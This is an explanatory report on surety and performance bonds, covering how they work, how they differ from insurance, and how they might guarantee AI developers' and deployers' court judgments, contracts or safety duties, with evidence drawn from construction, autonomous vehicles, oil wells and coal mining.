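# Surety and performance bonds as financial assurance for AI developers and deployers

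## How a surety bond works and how it differs from insurance

A surety bond is a written guarantee that a company will meet a duty it owes to somebody else. The company is called the principal, and the customer, agency or other party it owes the duty to is the obligee. The surety, which in the United States is usually a division or subsidiary of an insurance company, takes responsibility if the principal fails to meet the duty. The bond states the most the surety normally has to pay, an amount called the penal sum, although it is not a penalty. After paying, the surety seeks repayment from the principal, usually under a separate contract called the indemnity agreement.

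Governments use bonds as financial assurance, meaning proof in advance that money will be available to meet an obligation. The US federal government has required them from its building contractors since 1894, according to NASBP's *9 Things Savvy Owners Should Know About Surety Bonds* (2024), a guide from the trade association of American bond agents. A bond could also guarantee the obligations of a company that builds AI models (a developer) or uses them in a product or service (a deployer). The AI company would be the principal, and a customer or a government agency would be the obligee. The mechanics are easiest to follow in construction, which has the longest and most settled practice.

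Instead of a bond, a company can provide financial assurance through a cash deposit, a letter of credit or self-insurance. A cash deposit is money the company hands over in advance and gets back if it meets its obligation. The District of Columbia accepts cash in place of a bond on its public contracts, according to a survey of bonding statutes by the Transportation Research Board (2019). A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the beneficiary once the beneficiary presents the documents the letter specifies. The bank then collects from the company, its customer. Self-insurance means the company shows it can cover the loss from its own funds, with no outside payer.

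### From application to signature

An owner who wants a bond requires one in the tender documents, and the contractor has to find a surety. The surety then reviews the contractor much as a bank reviews a borrower. NASBP's *About Surety Bonding* lists credit history, financial strength, experience, equipment, work in progress, management capacity and character among the factors it considers. A surety can refuse, and a contractor without a required bond cannot take the job. The US Small Business Administration backs bonds for small contractors who might not otherwise pass the review, and reimburses the surety for a percentage of its loss, according to Shahinian and Kantar's *Bond, Contractual and Statutory Provisions and the General Agreement of Indemnity*, a chapter of the American Bar Association's manual on bond defaults.

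A surety that accepts the contractor charges a premium, which NASBP says is usually 0.5% to 3% of the contract price and often around 1%. On a $10 million contract, that is $50,000 to $300,000, and often about $100,000. The contractor generally adds the premium to its bid, so the owner, whom the bond protects, ends up paying for it.

Before issuing the bond, the surety also wants the company to sign the indemnity agreement. In a closely held firm the owners usually sign too, as do their spouses, because contractors often keep assets in a spouse's name (Shahinian and Kantar). The signatories must repay whatever the surety pays in good faith, even if the contractor turns out to have owed the obligee nothing. The surety can demand collateral as soon as a claim arrives, before anyone has established liability. It also receives rights over the contractor's equipment and over money that customers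 owe the contractor on other jobs. Insurance Journal's *Understanding the Claim Process for Bonds vs. Insurance* (2021) points out that the principal has to reimburse the surety even without a signed agreement. The agreement gives the surety more people to pursue and faster ways to pursue them.

The Miller Act of 1935, now in the United States Code's *Bonds* (2023) subchapter, requires a contractor to provide two bonds before the federal government awards any contract above $100,000 to build, alter or repair a public building or public work. These are a performance bond, which guarantees the work and protects the government, and a payment bond, which protects the people who supply labour and materials. Congress left the size of the performance bond to the contracting officer. For contracts above $150,000, however, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Amount required* section sets a default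 of 100% of the original contract price, which rises if the price rises, unless the officer finds that a smaller amount is enough. Because the amount is based on the contract price, nobody has to estimate a worst case. Most states have copied this arrangement in statutes known as Little Miller Acts.

### Default, investigation and payment

The wording of the bond determines what happens when a contractor fails. The American Institute of Architects' forms are perhaps the most common, and its *Document A312* (2010) sets out the steps in detail. The owner first notifies the contractor and the surety that it is considering declaring a default, and several days of talks may follow. If talks fail, the owner declares the default, terminates the contract and notifies the surety. The owner must also agree to pay the rest of the contract price to the surety or to a replacement contractor. An owner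 that is itself in default, for instance because it hasn't paid the contractor, has no claim.

The surety must then act promptly, and it has four choices:

- keep the original contractor on the job, if the owner consents;
- finish the work itself, through agents or other contractors;
- take bids, bring the owner an acceptable replacement, and pay the extra cost;
- investigate what it owes and pay that sum, or deny the claim and give reasons.

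A surety that keeps the contractor often has to finance it, since a shortage of cash is a common reason for default. Sureties may also offer financial, technical or management help earlier to prevent a default. Finishing the work directly is riskier for the surety, because the A312 form caps its liability at the penal sum under the other three options but not under this one. Shahinian and Kantar give the example of a contract that makes the contractor responsible for any contamination on the site. A surety that took over the work could become responsible for the clean-up too, with no cap on the cost.

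Investigating a claimed default is hard because the owner and contractor usually give opposite accounts. In *Cates Construction, Inc. v. Talbot Partners*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1999, a developer had hired a contractor to build condominiums in Malibu within eight months, with a $3.9 million performance bond. The premium for that bond and a payment bond totaled $27,000. About six months after the deadline, the developer warned the surety that the contractor was about to default. The contractor walked off in December 1990. In January the surety declined to step in, saying the two sides had a legitimate dispute. By the time the surety began completing the job in March, the contractor was out of business, and in June the bank foreclosed on the project. The trial judge found that a proper investigation would have shown that the developer had already overpaid the contractor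 and that the contractor had abandoned the job without justification. The judge awarded the developer about $3.1 million against the surety and the contractor.

A jury added $28 million in punitive damages. An appeal court cut them to $15 million, and the Supreme Court removed them. California lets policyholders seek punitive damages from an insurer that handles a claim in bad faith. The court refused to extend that remedy to obligees under performance bonds, reasoning that they can negotiate a bond's wording and choose another contractor if they dislike the terms. An obligee therefore has less leverage over a slow surety than a policyholder has over a slow insurer.

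The same judgment shows how much a surety's liability depends on the description of the duty. The bond never mentioned losses from delay, yet the court held the surety liable for them because the bond incorporated a construction contract in which time was "of the essence". Florida's Supreme Court had ruled the opposite way in 1992, treating a performance bond as a guarantee of completion only. The A312 form avoids this dispute by expressly listing delay costs.

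### A worked example

Take a $10 million contract with a $10 million performance bond. The owner has paid $6 million when the contractor defaults, and the cheapest acceptable replacement asks $6 million to finish. The owner still holds $4 million of the contract price and must put that in first. The surety pays the gap:

surety's payment = cost to complete + other covered losses − unpaid contract balance, up to the penal sum

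With no other losses, that is $6 million − $4 million = $2 million. If the delay had also cost the owner $500,000, the surety would owe $2.5 million. Either way, the owner gets its building for the agreed $10 million, and the surety seeks to recover what it paid, plus its legal and investigation costs, from the contractor and anyone else who signed the indemnity agreement.

Now suppose the contractor is bankrupt and its estate pays ordinary creditors ten cents on the dollar. The surety still owes the owner the $2 million but recovers only $200,000 from the estate. Without a bond, the owner would recover only that $200,000, because the contractor is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages it owes.

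| | Solvent contractor, bond | Bankrupt contractor, bond | Bankrupt contractor, no bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's total cost | $10 million | $10 million | $11.8 million |
| Paid by contractor or its estate | $2 million | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Surety's final loss | none | $1.8 million | no surety |

(The figures leave out the premium, interest and legal costs.)

The surety in the middle column can still try to recover its loss. It can pursue the owners and spouses who signed, keep any collateral it took, and collect money due to the contractor on other projects. If it recovers nothing, a $1.8 million loss uses up the entire 1% premium from eighteen contracts of the same size. This is why a surety reviews a contractor carefully at the start, and why it worries less about whether the contractor will make mistakes than about whether the contractor will be able to pay for them.

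### Licence bonds and judgment bonds

Construction bonds are known in the trade as contract surety. HUB International, an insurance broker, distinguishes this from commercial surety, which covers most other bonds. The distinction matters for AI because bonds are already used in building the industry's data centres, but they don't cover how its models behave. *Infrastructure Projects Spur Growth and Help Fuel Profits for U.S. Surety Insurers*, a report from the insurance rating agency AM Best, lists data centres among the projects that create demand for surety bonds. A performance bond on a data centre guarantees that the builder will finish the building.

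Some businesses must post a licence or permit bond before they may trade. A car dealer, for example, posts one with the state, and the surety is liable if the dealer breaches the duties that the licensing law attaches to the bond. The bond isn't tied to a single project, and the legislature decides who may claim on it, sometimes only the agency and sometimes customers as well. Under the A312 performance bond form, by contrast, only the owner or its successors can sue on the bond, so a passer-by injured by falling scaffolding has no claim on it. The owner generally has only two years from the default to sue.

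A third arrangement guarantees payment of court judgments. The claimant must first sue the principal and win, and the surety pays if the principal does not. Losing defendants post these bonds when they appeal, so that the winner can still collect if the appeal fails. A regulator can also require one before any accident has happened. The surety has little left to investigate, because a court has already decided who owes what. But the injured person has to wait, because the surety owes nothing until the lawsuit is over.

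### The contrast with liability insurance

Contractors often buy both liability insurance and a surety bond for the same project (Leach, *Does a General Contractor's Liability Insurer Have a Duty to Defend*). The insurance protects the contractor against claims for damage it accidentally causes to others, and the insurer commonly defends the lawsuit. The bond protects the obligee, and the contractor gets no cover from it despite paying for it. A California court held, for example, that the surety on a car dealer's bond had no duty to protect the dealer as an insurer would protect a policyholder.

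Bonds and insurance also differ in who bears the loss. An insurer generally cannot recover a covered loss from its own policyholder, even a negligent one, so it spreads the loss across everyone who pays premiums. A surety can recover its loss from the principal and expects to do so. A bond therefore gives the obligee a second party to collect from, but the principal still bears the full loss while it remains solvent.

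An insurer therefore sets its premium from expected claims across many policies, while a surety prices a bond more like a loan and in theory expects no losses. In practice sureties do have losses, but they are low by insurance standards. Merchants Bonding's *2025 Annual Report*, using figures from the Surety & Fidelity Association of America, the sureties' trade association, gives an industry loss ratio (losses as a share of premium) between 10.8% and 17.8% in each year from 2021 to 2024, and 20.5% for the first nine months of 2025. AM Best's figure for the same nine months is also 20.5%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End*. But its figure for the first nine months of 2024 is 24.9%, well above the 15.9% that Merchants reports for that full year, so the general level of losses is clearer than whether they are rising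 or falling. For all American property and casualty insurance, IA Magazine's *Big 'I' Releases 2026 Market Share Report* (2026) gives a 2025 loss ratio of 57.3%.

A general contractor can protect itself against subcontractor default with either bonds or insurance. It can require a bond from each subcontractor, or it can buy subcontractor default insurance, a two-party policy that typically covers all of them at once. Shahinian and Kantar note that the insured subcontractors do not undergo the scrutiny a surety would apply. A surety would also handle any default under a bond, while a general contractor with insurance must resolve the default itself, pay the costs upfront, and then claim back the amount above a high deductible.

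Sureties and insurers also have different defences against claims. A surety can raise any defence that the principal has, so it owes nothing if the principal did not breach the contract. It also has its own defences, for example if the obligee and principal changed the underlying obligation without its consent, or if the obligee skipped a step that the bond requires. An insurer relies instead on the limits and exclusions of its policy and on the policyholder's conduct. Many courts hold a surety only to the strict terms of its bond, but interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer who drafted it.

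That last defence matters most when the wrongdoing is deliberate. California public policy bars insurance cover for a policyholder's wilful acts. Yet the Supreme Court of California recounts that a lower court saw no conflict with that policy in making a surety pay an interest penalty that arose from a contractor's conduct, because the surety could seek reimbursement from the contractor.

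## What an AI bond could promise and when it would pay

A surety owes nothing until the principal fails in a duty, so an AI bond needs a duty whose breach someone can prove. An AI company could promise to pay court judgments against it, to perform a contract with a customer, or to obey a safety rule. California already accepts bonds that cover court judgments from companies that make autonomous vehicles.

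### Paying court judgments

Since September 2014, a manufacturer that wants to test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads has had to show that it can pay $5 million for accidents, through insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. If it chooses the bond, the manufacturer is the principal, and the California DMV's official form, *Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Surety Bond* (2020), names the People of the State of California as the obligee. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Surety Bond* (2024) section, the surety becomes liable if the manufacturer fails to pay a final judgment for injury, death or property damage from an accident involving a vehicle it was operating.

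Self-insurance is the easiest option for a large company. The California Code of Regulations' *Certificate of Self-Insurance* (2024) requires the manufacturer to submit audited accounts showing a net worth of at least $5 million over the previous three years. The largest AI developers would easily pass such a test, so a similar rule for AI models would in practice leave the bond to smaller companies.

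California rewrote its autonomous-vehicle rules in April 2026 but kept the $5 million requirement for testing. The deployment rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, cover vehicles that operate on public roads outside a testing programme. They allow the same three forms of evidence, and a manufacturer must provide it in addition to its evidence for testing. A company that uses bonds for both therefore needs two, and a person hit by a test vehicle can't claim on the deployment bond.

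One of the bond's two main weaknesses, common to all judgment bonds, is that it pays nothing before a final judgment, and many claimants never get one. For example, the family of a woman killed by an Uber test vehicle in Arizona settled within weeks, and General Motors settled with a motorcyclist over a crash in San Francisco (Miller, 2018, *Waymo's Driverless Application Is Scrubbed of Insurance Details*). A claimant who settles with a failing company may have no claim on the bond unless a court enters the settlement as a judgment.

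The other weakness is the fixed penal sum. The DMV's form limits the total paid on all claims to $5 million, however many vehicles the company tests and however many people they injure. If three people each won $4 million against a manufacturer that had no money left, they would share $5 million, or about 42 cents for each dollar awarded.

The surety can also cancel the bond, although it stays liable for "acts, omissions, or causes which arose before" the cancellation. That wording is easy to apply to a car crash, which has a date, but would be harder to apply to an AI model. A developer might release a model in March, have its bond cancelled in June and face a lawsuit over something the model did in September. The parties could dispute whether the cause arose in March or in September, so an AI bond would have to define when a cause arises.

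There appears to be no public count of how many manufacturers choose the bond. Audi, which received California's first testing permit in 2014, posted one, according to In Compliance Magazine's *California Issues First Self-Driving Car Permit*. Waymo used insurance in 2018, and Consumer Watchdog complained in *California DMV Must Release Waymo's Robot Car Insurance Details* that the public could not see the policy limits because Waymo had called them trade secrets. A specialist at the insurance broker Marsh told Business Insurance, in *California offers options for prototype coverage*, that cover for test vehicles was very difficult to arrange at first but had since become fairly straightforward. Bonds may be most useful while a technology is new and insurers are wary of it, though two companies are weak evidence for this.

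A further problem with a judgment bond for AI models is that liability may be harder to establish than after a road accident. A road accident has a location, a vehicle and a company that was operating it, and courts have handled such cases for a century. Someone harmed by an AI system's output may first have to show which model produced it, and then persuade a court that the developer is legally responsible. The bond would only ensure that some money is available once they had done both.

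### Performing a contract

A bond could instead guarantee that an AI company will fulfill its contract with a customer. The company is again the principal, but the customer is the obligee, and the bond pays if the company fails to deliver what the contract describes. The parties don't have to wait for a court ruling if the contract says how they will decide whether the work succeeded.

The most detailed proposal of this kind is the Agentic Risk Standard. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) designed it for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Three of the paper's seven authors work for the agent payments firms t54.ai and Virtuals, so they have a commercial interest in standards like this one.

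The standard separates tasks by what the user has at risk. If an agent produces a slide deck or a report, the user can lose only the fee, so a third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator has checked the work. If an agent makes trades or exchanges currency, it needs the user's own money before anybody can check the result. For these tasks the standard adds an underwriter, which charges a premium, may demand collateral from the company providing the agent, and promises to reimburse the user for specified failures.

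The paper's running example is a user called Andy, who wants to exchange $10 into Canadian dollars. Andy and the agent company agree on a $2 fee, which goes into escrow. The underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and asks the company to lock up $1 as collateral. If Andy declines the premium or the company refuses the collateral, the exchange can go ahead only if Andy signs a statement accepting the full risk. Otherwise the company receives the $10, makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt. The remaining steps are:

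1. The evaluator compares the receipt with the signed agreement and records a pass or a fail.
2. The fee goes to the company after a pass, or back to Andy after a fail.
3. The company gets its collateral back, or loses some or all of it if the failure is one that the policy penalises.
4. Andy files a claim stating the type of failure, the loss and the evidence, and the underwriter pays the loss up to the policy limit.

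This differs from a surety bond because Andy, whom the cover protects, pays the premium directly, and the underwriter has only the collateral, with no indemnity agreement. If the whole $10 disappears, the underwriter can keep the company's $1 but bears the other $9, whereas a surety would pursue the company for the full amount. The arrangement is closer to insurance with a deposit from the company that might cause the loss.

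Hua and colleagues tested the standard in a simulation of 5,000 transactions. They drew the amounts at random, with a median of about $55, and gave each transaction its own chance of failure, averaging 15%. The underwriter demanded more collateral as its estimate of the risk rose, and set the premium at its expected remaining loss plus a markup. Users bought cover when the loss they expected exceeded the premium. Fewer agent companies would take part as the collateral rose. While 90% would post a negligible amount, only 10% would post the full value of the transaction. When a company refused, half the users went ahead without cover.

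With no markup and perfect knowledge of the risks, users bought cover for 44.6% of transactions and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost 1,412. A 10% markup left it with a surplus of 3,419. At a 100% markup, users bought cover for only 12.6% of transactions, and their average loss fell by 24%. Separately, collateral prevented between 12% and 23% of failures across these runs, because some risky transactions never went ahead.

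In the paper's results, an underwriter that misses every risk would sell cover for 82% of transactions and finish with a deficit of 67,483. The high uptake isn't surprising, because under the paper's formula such an underwriter charges nothing. The example still shows why a customer should ask whether the guarantor can pay, and not just how many people have bought the guarantee.

These numbers describe how the mechanism behaves, and the authors did not calibrate them to real agents. The loss figures also leave out the premiums users paid. More importantly for bond design, the simulation reveals the true outcome of every transaction after it ends, so nobody disputes whether the agent failed. A bank receipt might provide nearly the same certainty for a currency exchange. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination, defamation and loss of privacy have no agreed measure in money, and a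 bond for those harms would be much harder to write.

### Performance guarantees and software contracts

Some AI vendors guarantee their own products. *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees* (Selarnick and Hoffnagle, 2025) advises them to define performance precisely, for example as a level of accuracy or a percentage of uptime, and to state whether the guarantee still holds after the model is updated or retrained. The same advice would apply to a bond, since a surety that has guaranteed one version of a model may object to paying for failures of the next version.

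A vendor's own guarantee is worth little if the vendor goes bankrupt. Insurance that the vendor buys to cover its payouts may not help, because the customer, unlike the obligee of a bond, normally has no direct claim on the insurer. If the guarantee covers events outside the vendor's control, a state regulator may also treat it as insurance, which the vendor would need a licence to sell. Selarnick and Hoffnagle call this a legal grey area and suggest keeping cover close to the price of the product. That limit may suit the vendor, but a customer can lose far more than the price of a subscription.

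The best evidence on whether sureties would bond this kind of work is discouraging. It comes from state governments, several of which have required performance bonds on software contracts. North Dakota asked for a 20% bond from the company building its new pension system. Nearly 90% of the sureties the company approached refused, and the rest wanted collateral for the full amount, according to *Leaving Performance Bonds at the Door for Improved IT Procurement* (2012), a brief from NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. The company passed the cost of tying up that money on to the state.

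According to the brief, sureties know how to evaluate a failed building project but struggle to evaluate failed software. A replacement contractor can usually finish a half-built bridge, but North Dakota found it cheaper to start a failed program over than to repair it. In such cases, most of the surety's usual options after a default have little value, so it is left with paying money.

California used to require a bond for 50% of the contract value whenever it paid for software in stages, but it relaxed that rule in 2007. NASCIO (2016) urged all states to stop requiring performance bonds from technology vendors. NASCIO had written the 2012 brief with TechAmerica, a trade association of those vendors, and took much of its argument from another industry group, so the case against bonds comes largely from companies that would have to buy them. However, ACF, a federal agency that helped pay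 for state computer systems, had reached a similar view in older guidance, finding that careful payment terms and liquidated damages (sums the contract fixes in advance for a breach) gave states enough security.

Virginia still allows these bonds. *IT performance bonds*, from the state's technology agency (VITA), permits them in addition to a supplier's professional liability insurance but never in its place, because the insurance doesn't pay when the supplier goes bankrupt. Covering that gap is probably the best argument for bonding an AI contract. A hospital or state agency that has built its work around a small AI company's product would need money to replace it if the company closed, even if the product had never made a mistake. But a patient harmed by the product would normally have no claim on the bond.

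### Obeying a safety rule

A bond could also guarantee that a developer will follow a safety rule, including a commitment the developer itself has published. The developer would be the principal and a government agency the obligee. A breach of the rule would trigger the bond whether or not anybody had been hurt, so it could pay before an accident. Its weakness is that a breach could be hard to prove.

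California's autonomous-vehicle rules contain both precise and vague standards. A manufacturer must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct its vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of a message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A surety could check compliance with either duty from a log. But the DMV can also revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", a term that the rules do not define, as the law firm Covington points out. A surety asked to pay on that ground would have good reason to refuse until a court ruled.

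Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It is easy to prove that a company failed to submit one, but proving that the argument was wrong may take a panel of engineers.

The same test can be applied to duties that an AI developer might accept:

| Duty | Evidence of a breach | What the developer could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
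| Report a serious incident within 72 hours | Dates of the incident and the report | When it had reason to believe that an incident had occurred |
| Run a named test before release, and withhold any model that scores above a set limit | Test logs and the release date | Whether the test measured the right thing, and whether the tested model was the one released |
| Prevent unreasonable risk | Expert opinion | Nearly everything |

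New York's AI safety legislation will impose a similar reporting duty. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *New York S 8828*, developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or reasonably believing, that it happened. The legislation also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, due to open in January 2027, which could serve as the obligee. Private individuals cannot sue under the legislation, so an agency would probably have to make any claim on a bond.

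Even if a breach can be proved, it may be unclear how much the surety owes. A construction bond pays the cost of finishing the work, but a report that arrives a day late may cause no loss. An AI bond would therefore have to set a sum for each breach in advance, which would make it resemble a fine with a guaranteed payer. If the bond covers a commitment the company has published, the company can also change that commitment, so the bond would need to attach the text from a given date and specify who may approve changes.

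Legislators have so far written duties of this kind without attaching bonds to them, and no American bill of 2026 appears to require AI companies to post one. A House bill from June 2026, for example, would make developers of advanced AI report serious incidents to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

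### Choosing between the developer and the deployer

California largely avoids the question of whom to bond, because the manufacturer that holds the permit is responsible for both the vehicle and its software. Elsewhere in the AI industry, a deployer often rents a model from a developer and cannot inspect how the developer trained or tested it. A surety reviewing the deployer couldn't inspect the model either. The surety could judge the deployer's finances and use of the model, but it would be guaranteeing the results of the developer's work.

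The Agentic Risk Standard requires the company that provides the agent to post the collateral, even if the fault lies in a model it rents. This is simple for the user, who has one company to deal with, but a small deployer could lose its collateral over a defect it had no way of finding. Bonding only the developer creates the opposite problem, because a developer can't control a deployer that ignores its instructions or connects the model to equipment it was never meant to run.

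Hawaii Legislature's *HB 2500* (2026), a bill on algorithmic decision systems, would under certain conditions make the developer and deployer jointly and severally liable when the deployer's use of the system breaks the law. The injured person could collect the full amount from either company. A bond could likewise name both companies as principals and leave them to divide the cost by contract. The surety would probably seek repayment mainly from the richer one.

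For the other duties, it makes more sense to bond the company that can carry them out. The developer would be bonded for testing a model before release and reporting the results, and the deployer for delivering a service to its own customers. A deployer that wants protection against defects in the model can ask the developer for a separate bond in its favour, as a general contractor does with a subcontractor.

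## How bonding changes a company's incentives, and what it has done in other industries

A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harm that would exceed its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 judgment. That person will treat it exactly like a $30,000 judgment, because either one takes everything. They also have little reason to buy full insurance, since 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else.

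In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x), and an accident causes harm L. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)L. But a risk-neutral company that is liable for any accident it causes, and whose assets y are less than L, minimises x + p(x)y, so it spends too little on care. It may also take up a dangerous activity that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

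### A worked example of the incentive

Suppose a company has $100 million and could cause an accident that costs other people $1 billion. A $5 million precaution would cut the probability from 2% to 1%. That reduces the expected harm by $10 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But the company can lose only its $100 million, so the precaution saves it just $1 million, and it won't pay $5 million for that.

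A negligence rule would help a little. If taking the precaution freed the company from all liability, the company would save 2% of $100 million, which is still only $2 million.

Now suppose the law requires a $500 million bond that pays any court judgments the company can't pay. A surety that charges exactly its expected loss would want $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. The company's gain from the precaution rises to $6 million, so it takes the precaution. When the premium reflects the precaution, the general formula is:

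company's gain = fall in probability × (company's assets + bond amount)

The size of the bond therefore matters. In this example, a $50 million bond would raise the gain to only $1.5 million, and any bond below $400 million would leave the precaution unprofitable.

If the surety cannot tell whether the company has taken the precaution, it will charge the same premium either way, and the gain falls back to $1 million.

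| | No bond | $500 million bond, surety observes the precaution | $500 million bond, surety cannot observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's gain from the precaution | $1 million | $6 million | $1 million |
| Does it spend the $5 million? | No | Yes | No |
| Victims receive after an accident | $100 million | $600 million | $600 million |

(The figures leave out the surety's expenses and profit, and the small effect of the premium on the company's assets.)

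Even with the bond, the victims are $400 million short. The company has already paid them all its own money, so the surety can recover nothing under the indemnity agreement and bears the $500 million loss as an insurer would.

The bond can also stop a project that should not go ahead. Without a bond, a company whose project would earn $8 million counts only $2 million of expected accident costs, so it proceeds. With a bond and an observant surety, it faces $11 million in costs from the precaution, the premium and the remaining risk to its own assets, so it would drop the project. Society would be better off, because the precaution and the remaining expected harm together cost $15 million.

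### The surety as a monitor

Compulsory insurance has a similar effect when the insurer can observe the company's precautions, but it can make matters worse when the insurer can't. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. With its own assets protected, the utility might cut back on inspections or staff training that the insurer doesn't see. An insurer can restore part of the company's stake with a high deductible. A bonded company still has its own assets at stake, so its gain in the example above never falls below $1 million. Kuwana (2010) found, in a model of environmental risk, that a surety bond can sometimes control the risk better than liability insurance.

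Besides adjusting the premium, a surety can make the bond conditional on a precaution. Taking collateral from the company stops the owners from withdrawing that money before a claim arrives, though it doesn't increase what the company can lose. An indemnity agreement, in which the owners promise to repay the surety, does increase the amount at stake. Shavell notes that extending liability to people who have assets and control over the company can reduce risk, and an indemnity agreement creates a similar liability by contract. These measures all depend on the surety knowing which precautions matter.

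### Texas oil and gas producers

The best evidence that bonding changes behaviour comes from Texas. Oil and gas operators have to plug wells that stop producing, and a badly run well can pollute groundwater. A small operator could avoid these costs by going bankrupt. In 2001 Texas passed a law that required all operators to post a bond. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies the law's effects, though it calls the bond requirement an insurance requirement.

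From March 2002, the rule applied to each company when its licence came up for renewal. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, the regulator had assigned the renewal months and companies could not manipulate them. Otherwise similar companies therefore came under the rule at different times. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the bond from the effect of a change in the oil price, which would have reached all of them at once.

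Small companies' environmental records improved substantially and their production fell. Among companies that stayed in business, oil production at the smallest 80% dropped by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% produced as much as before. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that its social cost may have exceeded its benefit.

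*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), a summary of the study, compares violations of water-protection rules in the two years before and after the law passed. Violations by small drillers fell noticeably, while those by large drillers did not change meaningfully. Part of the improvement came from better practices and part from the worst offenders leaving the market. Premiums depended on a driller's finances and safety record, so Texas roughly resembles the middle column of the table above. But drilling is an old business and the state already recorded violations, which gave bond providers an advantage they would lack with AI.

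Even with the rule, Texas had nearly 8,900 orphan wells in 2025, meaning wells whose owner is bankrupt or no longer exists, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The state regulator estimates that plugging those approved for state-funded work will cost $202 million, a record for the programme, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute. Some of these wells may predate the bond rule, but a bond can improve an operator's behaviour and still leave the state with a large bill.

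### Whether the bonds cover the clean-up

Bonds for wells on federal land were far too small to cover clean-up. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2019 that the average bond was $2,122 per well, against an estimated clean-up cost of $71,000. The figures appear in a fact sheet from the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025). The government had set the minimum bond amounts in 1951 and 1960 and did not raise them until June 2024.

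An operator can now cover all its federal wells in one state with a minimum bond of $500,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). That would pay to clean up about seven wells at $71,000 each. The government can ask for more if an operator has a history of violations or its wells look unusually expensive to clean up.

A 2025 report to the New Mexico Legislature shows how such a shortfall builds up. The state had authority to plug roughly 700 abandoned wells and would probably have to plug another 1,400. More than 3,000 others were still producing, but so little that their expected clean-up costs far exceeded their future revenue. Some states have begun to require larger bonds to cover this risk. Utah now does so for companies with many low-producing wells, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned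 wells* (2026).

Coal mining has a better record, because regulators base each bond on the estimated cost of restoring that mine. Mine operators forfeited more than 450 bonds and other assurances between July 2007 and June 2016, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). The money covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. Regulators had not yet determined whether it was enough in the rest. Among the cases they had determined, it was enough about 70% of the time.

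The shortfalls often came from something the estimate had left out, such as water pollution or mining that departed from the approved plan. Regulators can ask for a larger bond when costs rise, but a failing company may not be able to provide it. In 2014 Utah asked a coal operator that had filed for bankruptcy the year before to add $195,000 to its $445,000 bond. The operator never did, but the state expected the original amount to be enough.

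A bond that is too small can make breaking the rule cheaper than following it. Indonesia required logging companies to post a bond for replanting but set it at a fraction of the replanting cost, so many companies forfeited the bond and left the land bare. Kysar (2010), in *Ecologic*, gives this example along with Colorado's Summitville mine, which had a bond of about $5 million and needed more than $150 million of clean-up. Kysar mainly blames regulators' unwillingness to demand enough. Regulators may also have a financial motive. Davis and Yang (2021), in *Why don't environmental bonds fully cover reclamation costs?*, show that a government trying to maximise its revenue may reasonably ask for less than the full cost.

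Despite these failures, bonding seems better than no financial assurance. Boyd reviewed American financial assurance rules and concluded that they significantly improve cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement, though the rules could be improved.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Some states let a coal company provide a self-bond, which is a promise to pay for the clean-up from its own funds. To qualify, a company needs a history of solvency and continuous operation. It must also have a credit rating of A or higher, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million in fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds can't exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States.

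These tests did not prevent a crisis. Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources all went bankrupt within ten months in 2015 and 2016, with roughly $3.6 billion of self-bonds between them, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016). Taxpayers nearly had to pay for the clean-up, according to Wyoming Public Media (2018).

Self-bonds are risky partly because a company's accounts can look healthy until shortly before it fails. GAO found that regulators struggled to assess coal companies' finances and to get replacement assurance from companies that no longer qualified for self-bonding. By then, a surety would also have good reason to refuse them. Falling demand for coal also weakened the whole industry at once.

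The federal mining regulator advised states in August 2016 to stop accepting new self-bonds. GAO urged Congress in 2018 to abolish them, but as of February 2026 it had found no law that did so. A landowners' group argued in 2018 that sureties were available at fairly low prices and that the companies still using self-bonds could afford them, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'*.

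A net-worth test like California's for autonomous vehicles could be especially misleading for a large AI developer. An accident that produced billions of dollars in claims might also drive away customers and investors, reducing the developer's net worth just as the claims arrived.

### Bonds for harm that nobody can estimate

Reclamation bonds work best when a regulator can estimate the cost of the clean-up. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposes a bond for activities whose harm is uncertain. The company posts an amount equal to the best current estimate of the largest possible damage. It gets money back as it shows that the worst case has not happened or would cost less than estimated. If damage occurs, the bond pays for repairs or compensation.

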